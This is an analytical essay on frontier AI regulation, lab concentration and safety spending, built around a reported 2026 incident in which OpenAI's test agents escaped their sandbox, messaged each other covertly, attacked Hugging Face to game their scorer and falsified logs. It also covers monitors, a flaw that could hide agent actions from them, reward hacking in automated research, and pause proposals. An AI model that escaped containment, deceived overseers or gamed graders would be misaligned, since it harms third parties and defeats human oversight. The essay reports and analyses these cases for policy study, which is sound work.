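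Some dangerous models may never have been near the threshold. AlphaFold, for instance, used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the American limit. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he similarly argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same weakness.

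The revenue test leaves a different gap. A lab that raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from most of SB 53's duties unless it had an affiliate with enough revenue. A single Western project that kept its best systems to itself, as Forethought fears, might therefore have to disclose less than an ordinary company with customers.

The most important gap for the breach was in the coverage of models that a lab uses only internally. California requires a public report when a developer releases a model, so a developer doesn't have to publish one for a research model that never leaves the lab. A large developer must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement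 and made the summaries confidential, according to the legislature's analysis. The EU AI Act has a similar gap because it mainly covers models that companies place on the market.

Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty can give companies a reason to do fewer or worse risk assessments, if they have to report only when they carry one out and the law doesn't specify how thorough it must be. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks themselves.

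One proposal would have every lab publish its audited compute spending each day, divided into training and inference. Its supporters argue that spending is much easier to define than risk, and that competitors would study the figures closely and raise the alarm if one lab suddenly used far more. This is a reasonable way to catch a lab that is close to AGI and secretly trying to pull ahead. But it would also tell every lab how close its rivals are, which can make a highly decisive race more dangerous. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially instead, but it would lose the rivals' help in interpreting them.

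Daily totals would not have helped in July. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's compute costs about $137 million a day, so a test that used $1 million of compute would have raised the total by less than 1%.

### The breach and its warning signs

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking and had turned off their usual safeguards. The models ran as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without supervision, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

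Most of the early history comes from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around their restrictions and start leaving each other messages | The report names nobody who noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' activity; they let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
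| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, adds restrictions and resumes testing | OpenAI, and the maker of the affected software |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
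| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, publish their reports | The public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know the agents had a message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. A regulator who had spoken to those leaders every week might therefore have heard nothing about the message board.

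On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that its agents had collected. It contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced, without yet knowing that it had caused an attack on the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to that attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail.

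### Why the law didn't require a report

On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.

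KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. This seems the better reading. They are less sure that the agents' behaviour counted as deception, and think the hardest requirement to meet would be a material increase in catastrophic risk. They wrote in July, before METR described how agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had altered parts of some. METR's account makes deception easier to argue, but it doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

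More fundamentally, a developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. They would let companies send a short notice first and the details later, so that reporting doesn't interfere with stopping the incident.

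A broader rule, requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment within 15 days of discovering it, could have given useful warning. If OpenAI had discovered the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack. If it had counted only the alert of 27 June as a discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, during the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the attack. But the state would have needed someone able to recognise the danger, and OpenAI's own responders had investigated the June alert and decided the test could continue.

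The Australian government waited far longer to hear about an AI incident involving Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Models have typically lost the top place on Epoch AI's index sooner than that, so a government could learn of an incident involving the leading model after another model had overtaken it. A 15-day reporting deadline would run only from the day the developer discovered the incident, so developers also need a duty to look for such incidents.

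### What was easier with few labs

Few organisations had models that could carry out such an attack, so there were few suspects. Even so, Hugging Face didn't name the attacker when it disclosed the breach. Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the breach to OpenAI by comparing credentials and other evidence, including the address of an OpenAI server that Hugging Face had found in its investigation. This would have worked even in an industry of a hundred labs, as long as the lab responsible was willing to compare its records with Hugging Face's.

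Concentration helped more with the investigation. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it had most of the records, and METR could study about 1,300 transcripts without negotiating with a dozen developers. But concentration can also make an incident larger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, and the attack developed because they could find each other and divide up the work. A small lab might not have been able to afford enough agents for this to happen.

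METR had so much material to review that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its access still led to findings that outsiders could not have reached alone. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. According to early accounts, they had broken in to steal the answers to their test.

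Because only a handful of companies were involved, politicians could quickly get most of them into one room. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of these incidents triggered California's law either. But KQED cautions that other developers' silence doesn't show that nothing had happened to them, and Mission Local describes a later Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, when agents took over a German website. Even with so few labs to watch, outsiders can't assume they know about every incident. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause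 investigations*.

None of these advantages helped before the attack. Outsiders knew that OpenAI was one of the most important companies to watch and roughly how many chips it had, but they did not know, and had no right to find out, that its agents had already reached the internet in May.

### Access on the company's terms

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and provided fuller data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using AI models and spent roughly $400,000 worth of them.

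OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another breach. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. So no independent party has examined what OpenAI knew in May and why it carried on, and the only detailed account comes from OpenAI. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about the company's organisational failures.

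OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR also says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting researchers in after future incidents. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

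An evaluator has more to lose from offending a lab when there are fewer labs. If there were thirty at the frontier, losing access to one would be a setback. With three, the evaluator would lose a third of its subjects, and with a single project it would have nothing left to do. Having few labs makes it easier to follow each one closely, but it also gives each lab more influence over the people who follow it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the models. A legal right to that access would let them write a harsh report without worrying that the lab would shut them out of the next investigation.

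Public regulators also depend on the labs for information. California receives summaries that the developers write, on a schedule they can propose. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

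New York will charge large developers a fee to pay for administering its disclosure rules, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Because the fee is compulsory, a lab can't threaten to withhold it as it could an invitation. Expertise is harder to secure than funding. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the staff to judge national security risks, and think states will need outside auditors. They also want states to share what they learn with the federal government, and criticise restrictions in some state laws, including Illinois', that would prevent this.

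Labs may also try to shape the rules. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The breach may have changed its position. Strict rules can also protect a rich company from competitors that can't afford to comply, but that concern is weaker here because SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties.

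### The White House accord, the FTC and the Commission

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, so the accord includes all five labs with the most compute. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts it with a June order that set up voluntary government checks on frontier models before release. Those checks would not have covered the main model in the breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

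The accord suits this kind of incident better because it applies during training as well as after release. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have controls that stop its models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor that also checks them, and a board committee that reads the audits and makes sure managers fix the problems. If these layers had worked at OpenAI in May, someone outside the research teams might have heard about the escape before July.

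The accord has no formal enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force, but in early December the deadlines were still voluntary. After meeting the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

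Under these terms, each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Companies' financial auditors work in the same way, but they answer to professional standards and public regulators as well as to the client. An AI auditor under the accord has no comparable regulator to turn to if the board ignores its findings, and nothing in the published commitments requires the audits to be public. (The industry has separately discussed embedded evaluators, independent testers with employee-like access inside a lab.)

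Some authorities can demand information without being invited to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, is examining several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Authorities could use such powers to find out what OpenAI's staff knew in May, which the invited investigators had agreed not to examine. But the FTC can enforce only existing laws. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them a "moat" against competitors. He is also a vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has to coordinate federal policy to keep America ahead in AI. The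 force is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

The European Commission's information requests have firmer legal backing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. If the documents are not enough, it can run its own evaluation of the model. These powers apply however many labs there are and whether or not they want to cooperate, but the Commission has to know what to ask for. In June 2026, hardly anyone outside OpenAI would have known to ask about agents leaving each other messages.

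## What large budgets have paid for in safety

Outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab, so they depend heavily on what it chooses to spend on safety. Supporters of concentration expect a rich lab to spend more, and in absolute terms they are probably right. But OpenAI's best-known safety pledge shows that a company can have plenty of chips and still not give them to its safety researchers.

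### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI started a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend, and the team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

The last three words made this a fixed amount, because chips that OpenAI secured later didn't count. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, so 20% of its compute at the end of 2023 would have been about 22,000 H100e, or 1.25% of its compute at the end of 2025. The amount could be larger if "secured" included chips on order. It could be smaller because OpenAI never said how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who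 said the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth.

By any of these readings, OpenAI seems to have fallen short. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. The team received a much smaller allocation in the company's quarterly compute budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% but doesn't explain what this is a share of.

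The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. In either case, OpenAI's total compute was growing quickly, so the shortage came from how the company divided it. Extra money doesn't necessarily help with this, because a successful product that pays for more chips also brings in customers who want to use them.

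### What replaced the team

After the resignations, Altman and Greg Brockman said OpenAI would concentrate on testing the models it was developing, with less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. Fortune (2024) reported that more safety researchers left that summer, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and the co-founder John Schulman. Senior people were still leaving two years later, when Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, among several recent departures.

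OpenAI now spends substantial compute monitoring its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

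This 20% is a share of the monitored inference, so it has a different base from the 20% in the pledge. If the inference that OpenAI monitors took up a tenth of its December 2025 fleet, monitoring would need about 35,000 H100e. That is only 2% of the fleet, but more than the estimate above for the whole Superalignment pledge. The two also differ in purpose, since monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves today, whereas the Superalignment team was trying to prepare for models that people might be unable to supervise at all.

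Safety staff who want more caution still depend on the company's goodwill. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could speed up progress but be harder to understand or control, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. They accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, and it denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Neither side has published the evidence, so outsiders can't check either account.

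### The amount and the share

One per cent of OpenAI's estimated computing power in December 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol that Britain opened to researchers in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Academics apply for a share of that machine, and all of it together is less than a third of 1% of OpenAI's compute. Even a lab that cared very little about safety could therefore give it more compute than most universities can get.

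A lab's spending on safety can also rise while safety's share of the budget falls. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 10 to safety. The next year it has 400 units and gives 20. Its safety researchers have twice as much compute, but the rest of the lab now has 380 units instead of 90.

Whether the amount or the share matters more depends on the work. The amount matters more for developing new training methods, because a method costs the same to discover whether one model uses it or a thousand do, and other developers benefit too if the lab publishes it. The share matters more for testing and monitoring, because the need for them grows with the number of models a lab trains and agents it runs. A falling share can mean that the lab is checking a smaller fraction of what it does, even if the safety budget has doubled.

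Anthropic's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks in simulated environments and receive rewards for success. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that in the spring of 2026 it was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flaws that let models cheat were getting through. Part of a large safety budget therefore goes to problems that a smaller lab wouldn't have created.

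### AI agents as safety researchers

Some useful safety research is cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do such research with little human help.

The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour for which researchers already had tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), making unsupported claims and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of a small open-weight model. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate system for scoring. Then they read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

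The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training has closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. With two tests, closing 0.4 of one gap and 0.1 of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. Closing half of one gap and none of the other gives zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one test.

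The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring system rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also kept back one test for each problem, and the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The improvements mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

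For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would have cost around $130 over that time, excluding the cost of chips. A researcher paid $150 an hour for the full eight hours would have cost $1,200.

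Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair contest, for two reasons. The humans had one attempt and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer would typically look about five points better than it was. The researchers at the leading labs might also have done better than the volunteers, with more time and more to gain.

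Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that is less affected by these problems. They compared 30 runs that started from the humans' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For this type of work, an experienced person's suggestion of where to start seems to add little, though people still had to choose and check the tests.

Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts was included in the reported results. But the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it, and a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring itself.

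### What only a frontier lab can study

If all 1,601 attempts used their full half-hour, the training took about 800 chip-hours, which one per cent of OpenAI's chips could have completed in under three minutes. So far, this is a weak argument for giant budgets, because a university group could afford to repeat most of the study, and Chen and colleagues have released the code.

In the final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and tried to improve an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version had been through some basic training but hardly any of Anthropic's usual alignment work. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the model to 65% on a simulated audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scores 72%.

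Only Anthropic could supply this model, whereas anyone can download a small open-weight one. The experiment matters because a lab may soon want to use its current model to align the next, and outsiders can't find out whether that works until the next model is already on sale. The 65% needs some caution because Sonnet 5 was working to improve performance on the same audit that produced the score. The result may be weak evidence about problems the audit doesn't cover.

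Anthropic describes another experiment, in which it deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automatic grader. Anthropic's released models did none of this to the same degree. The experiment suggests that careless training can produce the kind of behaviour behind the summer's breaches. It would be hard to do elsewhere because it needed a frontier-size model and a collection of flawed environments that no company would normally share.

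Compute could matter more for later studies of this kind. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and that studying them could take many long runs instead of half an hour on one chip. They also limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure. The disbanded Superalignment team was working on the opposite case, where a system is too capable for people to judge its work and an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

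### What the labs stopped in 2026

Large labs have also spent money to delay training models. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in 2026, mainly because they needed time to secure the places where they train and test models.

| When | Lab | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for RL | About a month |
| From April | Anthropic | Most new product features | Until each team met set security goals, mostly by early summer |
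| After the July breach | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the environments, a few of which were still off at the end of the month |
| September | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

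These stops were partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during August and restarted the large one on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, the company announced that it planned to make Astra available soon. Some of the work that stopped was safety work. Anthropic briefly suspended its own hacking tests as well as the outside ones, and it needs those tests to know how dangerous a model is.

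During an effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to help. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the move alongside the pauses that followed the July incidents, but both Anthropic and Fortune (2026) date its start to April. Outsiders were not yet pressing Anthropic about the breaches then, because the breaches had not come to light. Anthropic says it made the move because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. Protecting the model was good for both safety and business.

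The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ended its September pause on 1 October. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. It didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could easily have believed that training was still paused. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

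Giving up a release costs more than a short delay in training. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected such limits, but that result evidently didn't carry over to its successor. The testing budget still served its purpose, because OpenAI found the problem before the public got the model.

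### Money, pressure or liability

Relative to its budget, pausing costs a small lab no more than a large one, so wealth doesn't necessarily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could pause. OpenAI says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no figure. If the two-week pause idled a tenth of its compute, at the $137 million a day that OpenAI expects to spend in 2026, the waste was about $190 million. That is a huge sum for almost anyone else, but a lab a tenth of the size would have left only a tenth as many chips idle.

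Wealth makes more difference to what a lab can do during the pause. Much of the work of building the monitoring system and rebuilding the test environments is the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, and a start-up with 100 employees doesn't have 150 engineers to move to security.

The pauses were also short. Two weeks is less than a third of the median seven-week stay at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, so neither fell far behind the other. The models of racing described earlier predict that a lab will be more willing to slow down when its closest rival does the same. The two companies did not need an agreement to do this, since both had suffered similar incidents.

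Public pressure probably played a part. OpenAI claimed that the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and some evidence supports this. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had separate evidence in early August that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and it voluntarily told the White House about the delay. But it seems very unlikely that the company would have acted so quickly if the breach had not been so widely discussed in the industry.

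Fear of liability is harder to assess. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so its lawyers had an obvious reason to want the activity stopped. Neither lab mentioned legal risk in its public account, but companies rarely do when explaining such decisions. Liability can't easily explain Anthropic's freeze in April, which came months before the incidents it disclosed in July.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees the August pause as a good sign. Axios quotes her as saying that pacing means labs give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, whether they choose to or have to. The 2026 pauses fit that description for problems that engineers could fix in a few weeks. They are poor evidence of how a lab would handle a problem that might take a year to fix, while its competitors overtook it.

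### Staff, compute and grades

All the spending figures above come from the labs themselves, from unnamed sources or from rough arithmetic. OpenAI gives the compute used for monitoring as a percentage of the compute being monitored, but doesn't give the amount of either. Anthropic gives the number of engineers it moved but not how many it employs. Neither account gives the share of the company's staff or compute used for safety overall, and a lab could make that share look large or small by choosing whether to count security, content filters and customer support as safety.

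Independent ratings avoid some of this, though they are based on policies and practices rather than spending. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind grades in the C range in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range.

The three labs with the most compute did best on the index, which is some evidence that money helps. But Meta's lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the time and did no better than Chinese companies with a small fraction of it. Published policies and test results also count toward the grade, and large companies have more people to write them, so their grades may be inflated, yet none of the five richest labs got a B.

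## The 2026 call for a joint slowdown, and the antitrust suit against it

OpenAI and Anthropic independently stopped some of their training in 2026, and most of the work resumed within weeks. A lab can sustain a longer slowdown if its competitors slow down too, and four companies can agree on one more easily than thirty could. The same is true of agreements to raise prices, so deals among the few large companies in an industry get especially close scrutiny under competition law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly proposed a joint slowdown, and six days later four customers sued his company and three others, alleging that they had agreed to one.

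### Three steps towards a slower frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, employees of AI companies published a letter about pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they wanted government support for "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

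On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains how he arrived at this forecast.

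Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he also wants some of the time used for better testing and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

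He proposed three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
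3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

A limit on progress could take several forms. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, gives the example of a checkpoint, where a model that can break into software at a certain success rate has to pass particular alignment tests before its developer continues. Labs could also limit how much compute they train with, how they structure training runs, or how far they use AI to improve AI.

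Alaga and Schuett had already worked out such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and informs other developers, who pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. Pausing could be voluntary, part of an agreement between developers, triggered by a shared auditor, or required by law. The labs' legal risk would vary considerably between these versions.

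### What the other labs agreed to

Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

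Musk's version would achieve much less than Amodei's. Holding back a release can stop criminals from using a model, but it doesn't prevent a model from escaping while the lab is testing it, as one did in July. Labs' unreleased models would also keep getting further ahead of what the public and most regulators can see.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. So four of the five labs with the most compute supported some version of pacing, while Meta thought each company could decide for itself.

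On the same day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, which would mean the talks began before the essay appeared.

### When an agreement becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which courts read as covering only unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements, so a lab that slows down alone doesn't break it. An agreement between competitors to limit how much they produce is an output restraint. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as one, because it limits product quality and how quickly products improve.

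Price fixing is illegal per se, and so are "naked" output restraints, which have no purpose except to restrict production. The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court won't consider whether it did any good. If an agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts instead use the rule of reason and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms.

For example, four bakers who agree to bake 10% fewer loaves break the law per se. If they share the cost of testing flour for poison, a court would apply the rule of reason and almost certainly approve. A joint slowdown is more like an agreement to stop baking until the tests are finished, and it's unclear how a court would rule on that.

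A safety motive may not protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defence that competition is itself unreasonable. The argument that labs should stop racing because racing makes them careless is close to the one the court rejected.

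Even under the rule of reason, the labs would have to show that slowing down helps competition, perhaps because customers buy more AI when they trust it. Preventing a disaster that mostly harms people who aren't customers is hard to present as a benefit to competition. The plaintiffs could then argue that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. Holland & Knight expects courts to view labs much more favorably if they invest in safety research together but set their own development timetables.

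### Buist v. Anthropic

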